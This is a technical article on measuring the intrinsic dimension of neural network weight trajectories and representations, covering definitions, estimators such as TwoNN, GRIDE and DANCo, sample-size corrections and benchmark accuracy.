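# The intrinsic dimension of training trajectories and representations in deep networks

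## What does "intrinsic dimension" mean for a neural network?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the set locally. Its ambient dimension is the number of coordinates used to record it. A satellite receiver may give a ship's position as three coordinates measured from the centre of the Earth, but ships stay on the surface, where latitude and longitude are enough. The positions therefore have ambient dimension three and intrinsic dimension two.

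A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of weights and thousands of units in each layer, but researchers have often reported that the path of the weights during training, the gradients that drive it and the activity inside the layers vary in far fewer directions than these counts allow. How many fewer depends heavily on the definition of "intrinsic dimension", which can refer to the local degrees of freedom of a set, the number of straight-line directions over which the set spreads, or the number of coordinates that suffice to train a network. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from large groups of neurons. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding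 dimensionality of neural activity*, complain that different studies use different notions of dimensionality and lack even a common terminology.

### The objects that researchers measure

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) writes a network that predicts continuous quantities as f(x) = W h(x) + b. Here x is the input, h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and W and b are the weights of the final linear step. The vector θ contains all D adjustable numbers in the network. Training changes θ to lower the loss L(θ), which measures the average error on the training examples, sometimes with a penalty on large weights.

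The gradient of the loss is the vector of its D partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and takes a short step the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where gₜ is the estimated gradient at step t and η is the step size, or learning rate. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on is the weight trajectory. The gradients g₀, g₁, g₂ form a separate collection of vectors in the same D-dimensional space.

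The Hessian of the loss is the symmetric D × D matrix of its second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvalue also gives the curvature of the loss along that direction. The few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the dominant subspace, and all directions orthogonal to them make up the bulk subspace.

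A representation is the vector of activations that one layer produces for one input. Many inputs give a cloud of points, which researchers store as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each unit. In a language model, each layer produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) rather than one for the whole input. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use the last token's vector because it draws on all the preceding text and directly determines the predicted probabilities for the next token.

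Finally, a network can be represented by its output predictions, as a single point whose coordinates are the probabilities it assigns to every class for each input on a fixed list. Two networks with very different weights can have the same point if they assign the same probabilities.

### Local degrees of freedom

A d-dimensional manifold is a set that looks, near each of its points, like a slightly bent piece of flat d-dimensional space, and its intrinsic dimension is d. Sets too jagged to be manifolds need a more general definition, classically the Hausdorff dimension. To define it, we cover the set with pieces of diameter at most δ, raise each diameter to the power s, and add the results. We take the smallest total that any cover can achieve, then let δ shrink to zero. If s is too small, the total grows without limit, and if s is too large, it vanishes. The Hausdorff dimension is the value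 of s that separates these two cases. For a line segment of length 1 cut into n equal pieces, the total is n × (1/n)ˢ = n¹⁻ˢ, so the dimension is 1. Fractals such as the Cantor set have dimensions that are not whole numbers.

Pointwise dimension starts from a probability distribution μ instead of a bare set. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability mass within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

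d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r goes to zero.

If doubling a very small radius around a point multiplies the enclosed mass by 2ᵈ, the dimension at that point is d. This value can differ from point to point. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual nearest-neighbour estimators, which infer dimension from ratios of distances between close points, also target this local dimension.

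On a smooth manifold these definitions give the same answer. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) review several more (topological, box-counting and correlation dimension) and find that all of them equal d there, at least when the distribution has a density on the manifold. This agreement is probably why applied papers seldom specify which definition they use.

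The agreement also holds for finite sets, but it is unhelpful there. Every dataset is finite, and every finite set has dimension zero because a small enough ball around any of its points contains no other point. A one-dimensional curve can also pass through any finite collection of points, however scattered. Binnie and colleagues conclude that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own, and that only the underlying set it came from has one. An estimate therefore always depends on an assumption about what set the points were sampled from. This assumption is fairly natural for images but much less so for a weight trajectory, because a run of T steps visits T + 1 points, which have dimension zero, and joining them with straight segments gives a path of dimension one whatever the network did. Researchers who use the persistent homology dimension, a fractal dimension estimated from the growth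 of a minimum spanning tree, have to assume a limiting set behind the finite run.

### Linear dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) instead counts how many straight directions a cloud of points spreads over. It subtracts the mean from the data, computes the covariance matrix, and finds that matrix's eigenvectors, which are called the principal components. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the data along its component. The simplest summary is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic mention 80% as a common threshold and call the resulting count the embedding dimension. The term "linear dimension" covers this count and related measures.

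A threshold is arbitrary, so many authors prefer the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is K. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes the participation ratio, which never exceeds the rank.

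The effective rank does a similar job with entropy. Normalize the spectrum so that its entries pᵢ sum to one, then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This also lies between 1 and the rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues. The two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are the same.

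Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined effective rank using the singular values of a matrix. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) also used singular values in *RankMe*, where they applied the measure to judge image representations without labels. Li and colleagues report a number called RankMe too, but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring widens the gap between large and small entries and so lowers the result, which means that RankMe values from the two conventions are not comparable.

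### A curve of dimension 1 and dimension 20

Consider the closed curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 10t, sin 10t)

with t drawn uniformly from one full turn. One number, t, fixes the position, and a small ball around any point contains a short stretch of curve whose length is proportional to the radius. The manifold, Hausdorff and pointwise dimensions are all 1. But each of the twenty coordinates has variance 1/2 and no two of them are correlated, so the covariance matrix has twenty eigenvalues equal to 1/2. The participation ratio is (20 × 1/2)² / (20 × 1/4) = 100/5 = 20.

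The linear measures agree with one another here only because the eigenvalues are equal. Shrink the k-th pair of coordinates by a factor of k, so that the curve becomes (cos t, sin t, ½ cos 2t, ½ sin 2t, ...), and they come apart:

| Definition | Equal amplitudes | Amplitudes 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the covariance matrix | 20 | 20 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 19 | 11 |
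| Participation ratio | 20 | 4.4 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 20 | 6.9 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 20 | 14.7 |

The equal-amplitude curve also shows why the size of the neighbourhood an estimator uses around each point matters. Any two of 21 evenly spaced points on the curve are exactly √21 apart, so the points are the corners of a regular simplex, the 20-dimensional analogue of the tetrahedron. These distances give no evidence that the points lie on a curve. The single degree of freedom can be detected only in a much denser sample, where each point's nearest neighbours are just ahead of it and just behind it on the curve.

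Trained networks contain curves of this sort. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) analysed how language models represent the months of the year. They observed that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. From this symmetry they proved that word-embedding models place the months on a closed loop whose coordinates are cosine and sine pairs of increasing frequency. For the co-occurrence pattern that fits real text, the amplitudes fall roughly as 1/k at high frequencies, like those of the shrunken curve above. The predicted loop matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

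*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, keeps track of the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The count is one variable, but capturing 95% of the variance took six components because the averages trace an open, twisting curve. A linear readout after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might have suggested a straight line. The extra directions seem to matter to the computation, because replacing the count information inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a single direction could not keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, while a separate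 direction for each count would be wasteful.

With more than one degree of freedom, the same comparison can be made by applying PCA to the whole cloud and then to small patches of it. Dong and colleagues did this for a network that controls a simulated running robot, whose last-layer representations had an estimated ID of 3.6. On the whole cloud, the error rose sharply when they cut the number of components from five to four. On patches of 64 neighbours, it rose sharply when they cut from four to three. The representations therefore form a roughly four-dimensional surface that bends through a fifth direction.

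In all these cases the linear dimension is higher than the intrinsic dimension, and *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) treats linear dimension as an upper bound on intrinsic dimension. This is correct if linear dimension is measured by the rank, but not if it is measured by the participation ratio or the effective rank. For example, a flat ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the other nine has an intrinsic dimension of 10, but its participation ratio is 109² / 10,009, or about 1.2. A low participation ratio can therefore mean either that the data has few degrees of freedom or only that the variance is spread unequally among them.

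### Subspace training dimension

The remaining definition measures how many trainable parameters a network needs, rather than the dimension of a set of points. Let the weights be θ = θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is a starting vector, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and only the d numbers in z are trained. The subspace training dimension is the smallest d with which the network reaches a chosen share, often 90%, of the performance it achieves when all its weights are trained. Papers often call this number the intrinsic dimension of the task.

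The subspace training dimension can fall as the intrinsic dimension of the solution set rises. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and solves its task perfectly whenever three independent linear equations hold. The solutions then form a flat set of dimension 997. A random three-dimensional subspace through θ₀ will almost certainly cross that set, while a random two-dimensional one will almost certainly miss it, so the subspace training dimension is 3, the number of constraints the task imposes. In a real network, it also depends on the performance threshold, on how P is drawn, and on whether SGD can find a solution in the subspace.

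### The manifold hypothesis

Researchers usually expect low intrinsic dimensions because of the manifold hypothesis, which holds that many high-dimensional datasets, such as photographs recorded as thousands of pixel values, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. If so, this would help explain why learning from them is feasible, since the number of examples needed for tasks such as density estimation can grow exponentially with the dimension. The same reasoning extends to representations, because each layer's points are a function of the inputs, but there is no comparable argument for weight trajectories.

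A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, find this implausible for image data because a handwritten 8 should have more ways to vary than a handwritten 1. They hypothesize that the data lie on several disconnected manifolds M₁, ..., M_L, whose dimensions d₁, ..., d_L may differ. If all the dimensions were equal, this would reduce to the ordinary manifold hypothesis. If they differ, a single reported number depends on which definition of dimension is used. The Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is that of its highest-dimensional member, so if 99% of the data lie on a 5-dimensional manifold and 1% on a 12-dimensional one, the Hausdorff dimension is 12, while the average pointwise dimension is about 5.1.

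A generative model that passes random noise through one continuous network cannot produce a disconnected set. Brown and colleagues used this limitation to test for disconnected pieces, comparing one such model for a whole dataset with separate models for each class, using equal compute. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the separate models improved a standard image-quality score (FID, lower is better) from 19.1 to 13.5, whereas splitting the data at random worsened it to 23.7. Results on harder datasets were mixed. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the random split scored better on average than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, the separate models did much worse than the single one, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. There is broader evidence for unequal dimensions, as nearest-neighbour estimates varied widely between classes on five of six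 datasets, all except SVHN.

Researchers usually pair the objects and the definitions as follows.

| Object | What one point is | Definitions usually applied |
|---|---|---|
| Weight trajectory | All the weights at one training step | Linear dimension; persistent homology dimension |
| Trainable weights for a task | None: the measure is a training experiment | Subspace training dimension |
| Gradients | The gradient at one step | Linear dimension; share lying in the dominant subspace |
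| Loss Hessian | None: the object is a matrix | Number of large eigenvalues |
| Layer representations | One layer's activations for one input | Pointwise dimension, through nearest-neighbour estimators; participation ratio; effective rank |
| Output predictions | One network's predictions on a fixed list of inputs | Linear dimension |

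## How is dimension estimated from a sample of points?

A finite sample can never reach the zero-radius limit that defines pointwise dimension, so estimators instead compare two radii that are small but still take in some neighbours. If the points lie with roughly constant density on a d-dimensional surface that is nearly flat at this scale, the number N(r) within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵈ, so

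N(r₂) / N(r₁) ≈ (r₂ / r₁)ᵈ

Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of sample points within it by 2 on a curve, by 4 on a surface and by 1,024 in ten dimensions. Most local methods use this relation to estimate dimension. They differ mainly in which radii they compare and how they combine the results from different points.

### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. TwoNN infers the intrinsic dimension d from the distribution of the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ over the dataset.

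Let ω be the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume v₁ = ω r₁ᵈ, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume v₂ = ω (r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). Suppose the points form a Poisson process with constant density ρ, which means that they fall independently of one another, with an average of ρ points per unit volume. The extra volume a growing ball covers before it meets the next point then follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ, like the waiting time between random events that arrive at a steady rate. So v₁ and v₂ are two independent draws from this distribution.

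Their ratio R = v₂/v₁ does not depend on ρ, because a change in density rescales both volumes equally. For two such draws, the probability that R exceeds t is 1/(1 + t). The constant ω also cancels, which leaves R = μᵈ − 1. The ratio μ therefore exceeds a value m exactly when R exceeds mᵈ − 1, and this has probability m⁻ᵈ. The distribution function of μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, for μ ≥ 1

and its density is d μ⁻ᵈ⁻¹, a Pareto distribution. If we treat the N ratios as independent, the log-likelihood of the sample is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

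d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.02 and 1.15. Their natural logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.1823, 0.0198 and 0.1398, which add up to 0.486, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.486, or about 10.3.

Ratios close to 1 give a high estimate because volume grows fast with radius in high dimensions. A d-dimensional ball doubles in volume when its radius grows by a factor of 2^(1/d), which is also the median of μ. The median is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. High estimates therefore depend on very small differences between distances. A median ratio of 1.010 instead of 1.007 lowers the estimate from about 100 to about 70.

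Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives an unbiased version of the estimator, which replaces N with N − 1, and a confidence interval that is exact under the model. For the five ratios, the unbiased estimate is 8.2 and the 95% interval is 3.3 to 21.1. With 5,000 points, the interval would extend about 3% either side of the estimate.

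Facco and colleagues estimated d with a linear fit instead of the maximum-likelihood formula. They rearranged the distribution function into −ln(1 − F(μ)) = d ln μ, sorted the ratios, and used each ratio's rank divided by N as its value of F. They then fitted a straight line through the origin to the resulting points and took its slope as the estimate of d. They left out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points with a distant second neighbour can distort the slope. On a heavy-tailed test set of dimension 20, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. The same trimming would bias the maximum-likelihood estimate, raising it by about a third on data that fit the model perfectly.

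*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut, which sets F to one half so that d = ln 2 / ln μ, where μ is the median ratio. For the five ratios this gives 7.3, while the line fit gives 10.9 when the largest ratio is left out because its 1 − F is zero. All these versions converge on the same number in a large sample that fits the model, but they can differ on real data.

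### The Levina–Bickel estimator

TwoNN builds on an older method that uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, modelled how points accumulate as a ball around x grows. At radius t, new points enter at the rate f(x) ω d tᵈ⁻¹, which is the density f(x) times the surface area of the ball. Maximizing the likelihood over both the density and the dimension, out to the k-th neighbour, gives

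d̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(rₖ/rⱼ) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1, ..., k − 1

The maximum likelihood estimate of dimension at a point, using its k nearest neighbours, is one divided by the average log ratio between the farthest neighbour's distance and each nearer one's. With k = 2 it is 1/ln μ, where μ is the second neighbour's distance divided by the first's. Levina and Bickel showed that averaging with k − 2 in the denominator instead of k − 1 removes the bias to a first approximation, and that the variance is then d²/(k − 3), where d is the true dimension. In ten dimensions, the estimate from a single point with 20 neighbours has a standard error of about 2.4, so a useful estimate has to combine many points.

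Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average of the local estimates over all points, then averaged the results over k from 10 to 20. MacKay and Ghahramani objected that this does not follow from the likelihood. If every point has the same d, the likelihood of the whole sample is the product of the local likelihoods. Binnie and colleagues explain that this product is greatest when d equals the harmonic mean of the local estimates, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. For the five ratios, the local estimates at k = 2 are 20.5, 10.5, 5.5, 50.5 and 7.2. Their ordinary average is 18.8, mostly because of one point whose two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. Their harmonic mean is 10.3, which is the TwoNN estimate.

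The ordinary average is most biased at small k. Under the model, its expected value is infinite at k = 2. With the k − 1 formula, it is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), or 12.5% at k = 10 and 5.6% at k = 20. This bias probably explains much of why Levina and Bickel saw unreasonably high values at very small k. They attributed those values to the approximation not yet working.

Both averages are appropriate only when all the data has the same dimension. If half of the points lie on a 5-dimensional manifold and half on a 20-dimensional one, accurate local estimates have a harmonic mean of 8 and an ordinary mean of 12.5, and neither is the dimension of any part of the data.

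### Choosing the neighbourhood scale

Noise adds dimensions that are detectable only at short distances. A sheet of paper, for example, looks two-dimensional at a scale of centimetres but three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness. More data can make a TwoNN estimate of the underlying surface's dimension worse, because neighbours get closer together until the distances between them are mostly due to noise.

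Facco and colleagues demonstrated this with up to 50,000 points on a plane, with slight noise added in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 for random subsets of about 1,000 points and higher for larger subsets. They recommended computing the estimate on subsets of many sizes and looking for a plateau, a range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies this rule to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. It reports TwoNN estimates on a quarter of the data because the values changed least between a half and an eighth of the data.

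Taking subsets wastes data, so Denti and colleagues developed GRIDE, which keeps every point and looks at more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio μ of the distance to neighbour n₂ to the distance to a nearer neighbour n₁. Under the same Poisson model, the density of this ratio is

f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) ]

where B is the Beta function, a normalizing constant. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, this is the TwoNN density. In general there is no closed formula for the best d, but the log-likelihood has only one peak, which a computer finds easily. A scan sets n₂ = 2n₁ and increases n₁, for example through 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The outer ball then always holds about twice as many points as the inner one, so for large n₁ the estimate is close to ln 2 divided by the log of a typical ratio.

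Denti and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with noise added to all three coordinates. The spiral itself has dimension 1.

| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 50 points | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 2 and 4 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
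| GRIDE, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

GRIDE is clearly more precise, but its intervals account only for sampling error, assuming the model is correct. The interval around 1.560 excludes the dimensions of both the spiral and the noise. Its calculation also assumes that thousands of heavily overlapping neighbourhoods are independent. The estimates don't plateau across these four settings either. Denti and colleagues found that GRIDE estimates for uniform cubes of dimension 2 to 10 fall towards 1 as the neighbourhoods approach the size of the dataset, so it would be hard to identify the last row of the table as correct without knowing the answer in advance.

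*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for a plateau with a statistical test. Its method, ABIDE, enlarges the neighbourhood of each point until the test detects a change in density. It then draws a smaller ball inside each neighbourhood, with a radius τ times as large, and estimates d from the fraction of the neighbourhood's points that fall in the smaller ball, which should be about τᵈ. The test uses volumes, which depend on d, so ABIDE starts from the TwoNN estimate and alternates between choosing neighbourhoods and updating d. On the 70,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, the estimate fell from an initial 15.19 to 13.47. Scans over a fixed radius or a fixed number of neighbours showed no plateau on these images.

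### Correlation dimension and local PCA

Correlation dimension applies the same growth law to the whole dataset at once. Let C(r) be the fraction of all pairs of points that are closer together than r. If C(r) grows like rᵈ at small radii, then d is the slope of log C(r) against log r, which two radii are enough to estimate:

d̂ = [ln C(r₂) − ln C(r₁)] / [ln r₂ − ln r₁]

The user has to choose the radii, and the choice can change the estimate a great deal. For a video of a rotating hand, Levina and Bickel found two straight stretches in the plot, one giving a dimension of 3.9 and the other 19.7.

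Close pairs are also most common where the data are dense or low-dimensional, so these regions dominate C(r). If 99% of a dataset's points lie on a 5-dimensional manifold and 1% on a 12-dimensional one, as in the earlier example, the correlation dimension is 5. It would still be 5 with the percentages reversed, because r⁵ is much larger than r¹² once r is small enough.

Local PCA applies PCA to the k nearest neighbours of a point and estimates the dimension as the number of large eigenvalues. On a small patch of a smooth d-dimensional surface, the variance along the surface's d directions shrinks with the square of the patch's radius. The variance due to bending shrinks with the fourth power, so it becomes negligible on small patches. The variance due to noise does not shrink, so the patch must also be wide compared with the noise. The patch must contain more than d points, since k points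 span at most k − 1 directions around their mean.

The difficulty is deciding which eigenvalues are large. Binnie and colleagues review many rules, which can disagree even on a simple case. For a patch with eigenvalues 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.06 and 0.04, Kaiser's rule counts those above the mean and gives 2. Jolliffe's rule counts those above 70% of the mean and gives 3. Fukunaga and Olsen's rule counts those above a fixed fraction of the largest, and a fraction of 5% gives 4. Requiring 99% of the variance gives 5. A less arbitrary alternative is to shuffle each coordinate separately among the points, which destroys any relation between coordinates, and keep only the eigenvalues that exceed those of the shuffled data.

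Local PCA never returns more dimensions than the data have coordinates, but distance-based estimators can, because they don't account for the dimension of the surrounding space. A few points in a plane could have the same five ratios as the TwoNN example, which would give an estimate of 10.3.

### Linear dimension from few samples

Linear measures also depend on sample size. Once the mean is subtracted, P inputs span at most P − 1 directions, so a sample of 100 inputs can't have a linear dimension above 99. The participation ratio usually underestimates the dimension even when its value is well below this limit, and Chun and colleagues traced the error to specific terms in its formula.

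Let xᵢ be the representation of input i, and suppose for simplicity that the mean is zero. The sum of the covariance eigenvalues is then the average squared length of the xᵢ, and the sum of their squares is the average squared dot product over all pairs of inputs. The participation ratio is therefore

PR = (average of |xᵢ|²)² / (average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)²)

The average in the denominator includes pairs in which i and j are the same input. These make up 1/P of all pairs in a sample of P inputs, but a negligible share in an infinite population. Their terms tend to be large because every vector is perfectly aligned with itself, so they inflate the denominator and lower the participation ratio.

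For example, suppose that every representation has length 1 and points in a uniformly random direction in a 50-dimensional space, so the true participation ratio is 50. The average squared dot product is 1/50 for two different inputs and 1 for an input with itself. With 50 inputs, the denominator averages (1/50) × 1 + (49/50) × (1/50) = 0.0396, and the estimated participation ratio is about 25. The estimate is about 8.5 with 10 inputs and about 48 with 1,000. If we leave out the pairs of an input with itself, the denominator averages 1/50 for any sample size.

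Chun and colleagues apply this correction to both the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting the mean introduces products that involve three or four inputs, which they also average over distinct inputs. They correct for the sampling of units in the same way, because an experimenter who records a few hundred neurons has sampled from a larger population. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased, but they find it generally negligible compared with the bias they removed. In their tests on the activations of a large language model, the corrected value did not depend on the sample size.

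They also offer a version that corrects only for the sampling of inputs. This seems the better choice for describing a particular layer of an artificial network, where every unit is available. The full correction treats the layer as a sample from an unlimited population of units and estimates the dimension of that population, which can be higher.

Noise in the recordings is a separate source of error. Chun and colleagues remove it by presenting the same inputs twice and multiplying activations from one presentation by activations from the other, so that independent noise averages out. They can also give more weight to inputs near a chosen point, which makes the participation ratio a local measure.

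The correction works because the participation ratio is built from averages of products of activations. The effective rank contains logarithms of the eigenvalues, so the same method does not directly apply to it, and effective ranks computed from different numbers of inputs are hard to compare.

### Assumptions and software

| Method | Density roughly constant out to | Curvature | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
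| TwoNN | Second neighbour | Least affected | Most affected |
| Levina–Bickel | k-th neighbour | Error grows with k | Less affected as k grows |
| GRIDE | Neighbour n₂ | Error grows with n₂ | Less affected as n₁ grows |
| Correlation dimension | Larger radius | Error grows with the radii | Dominates at small radii |
| Local PCA | Not required, if neighbours cover all directions | Adds small eigenvalues | Adds small eigenvalues |
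| Corrected participation ratio | Not required | Counts bends as extra directions | Removable with two presentations |

Some methods are designed to correct for density and curvature instead of avoiding them. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) describes GeoMLE, which computes the Levina–Bickel estimate at several radii, fits a polynomial to the results, and extrapolates it to radius zero. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) objects that GeoMLE averages the local estimates rather than their reciprocals, the mistake that MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out.

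All the nearest-neighbour formulas also treat the ratios at different points as independent. This is never quite true, since two points that are each other's nearest neighbours share the same r₁, but the effect on the estimate seems to be small. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which thinning the sample to remove shared neighbours hardly changed the result. GRIDE uses only two distances per point, so it has less overlap than Levina–Bickel, which uses all k.

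Dependence among the points themselves is a much more serious problem. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced along a straight line, every point except the two at the ends has its two nearest neighbours at equal distances, so ln μ = 0. The two end points have μ = 2. The TwoNN estimate is therefore 1,000 / (2 ln 2), or about 721, although the line has dimension 1. A weight trajectory saved at regular intervals comes close to this case whenever the weights move steadily in one direction. The minimum-spanning-tree method, which researchers use more often for trajectories, does not rely on these ratios.

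Most of these estimators are available in free software. The Python package scikit-dimension covers the widest range, and Binnie and colleagues added many more to it for their survey. Denti and colleagues ran their GRIDE experiments with the Python package DADApy and the R package intRinsic.

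## How accurate are the estimators when the true dimension is known?

Researchers measure an estimator's error by sampling points from a surface of known dimension and comparing the estimate with the true value. One standard test surface is a 70-dimensional cube recorded in 71 coordinates. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested ten estimators on this cube and 23 other surfaces, drawing 2,500 points from each surface 20 times. On the cube, the Levina–Bickel estimator averaged 35.7 and TwoNN averaged 40.2, while DANCo and ESS, which use angles, averaged 70.6 and 70.0.

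| Surface | True dimension | Coordinates | Levina–Bickel | TwoNN | DANCo | ESS | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube | 10 | 11 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Medium cube | 24 | 25 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 24.5 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Large cube | 70 | 71 | 35.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Strongly curved surface | 12 | 72 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 24.0 |
| Surface with uneven density | 10 | 40 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
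| Paraboloid | 9 | 30 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

Angles help because the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the directions from a point to its neighbours come closer to perpendicular as d grows. ESS (expected simplex skewness) builds small simplices from the centre of a neighbourhood and some of its points. It compares their volumes with the volumes they would have if the edges at the centre met at right angles.

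DANCo (dimensionality from angle and norm concentration) measures the angles between neighbours and the ratio of the nearest neighbour's distance to a farther neighbour's. For each candidate dimension, it draws as many points as the data has from a uniform ball, then picks the dimension whose statistics best match the data's. Because the simulated balls are as sparsely sampled as the data, their statistics have a similar bias, which largely cancels in the comparison.

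DANCo's search stopped at 71, the number of coordinates, so it could not have overestimated the cube's dimension by much. But Huang and colleagues also placed a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud in 100 coordinates and let the search run to 100, and DANCo still returned 71.9. Local PCA's estimate of 71 is less impressive because it is just the number of coordinates. When Binnie and colleagues applied eight threshold rules to 5,000 points from the same cube, local PCA's estimates ranged from 1.0 to 55.2.

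### Why underestimation grows with dimension

TwoNN's estimate is 91% of the true dimension for the small cube, 78% for the medium one and 57% for the large one. The nearest-neighbour formulas assume that points evenly fill the ball around each point, which is false when the ball extends past the edge of the data.

The largest ball that fits inside a solid cube with sides of length 1 has radius 1/2. For this ball to contain one sample point on average, the sample needs about 400 points in ten dimensions, 40 million in twenty and 5 × 10⁴³ in seventy. With only 2,500 points in seventy dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 2.6 away, while the average distance between two points is 3.4. A ball of radius 2.6 sticks out of the cube in every coordinate direction, so much of the volume it gains as its radius r increases is empty, and the number of points inside it grows roughly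 as r⁴⁰ instead of r⁷⁰. TwoNN measures the growth at this radius fairly well, but the radius is far too large for the exponent to match the true dimension.

Eckmann and Ruelle published a related limit for correlation dimension in 1992. Suppose the data have diameter L and the smallest radius we use is ε. If the number of close pairs grew as rᵈ all the way up to L, about N²(ε/L)ᵈ pairs would be closer than ε. At least one such pair must exist for the method to work, so

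d ≤ 2 log N / log(L/ε)

With 10,000 points and a radius ratio ε/L of 0.1, the limit is 2 × 4 / 1 = 8. At the same ratio, raising the limit to 20 would take 10¹⁰ points, and raising it to 70 would take 10³⁵.

Binnie and colleagues object that the growth law does not generally hold up to the full diameter, so the limit is better treated as a rough guide. The limit also depends heavily on the ratio. With a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.1, even 2,500 points allow a dimension of about 54. TwoNN uses the nearest neighbours however far away they are, so it can work at large ratios and return 40 from so few points.

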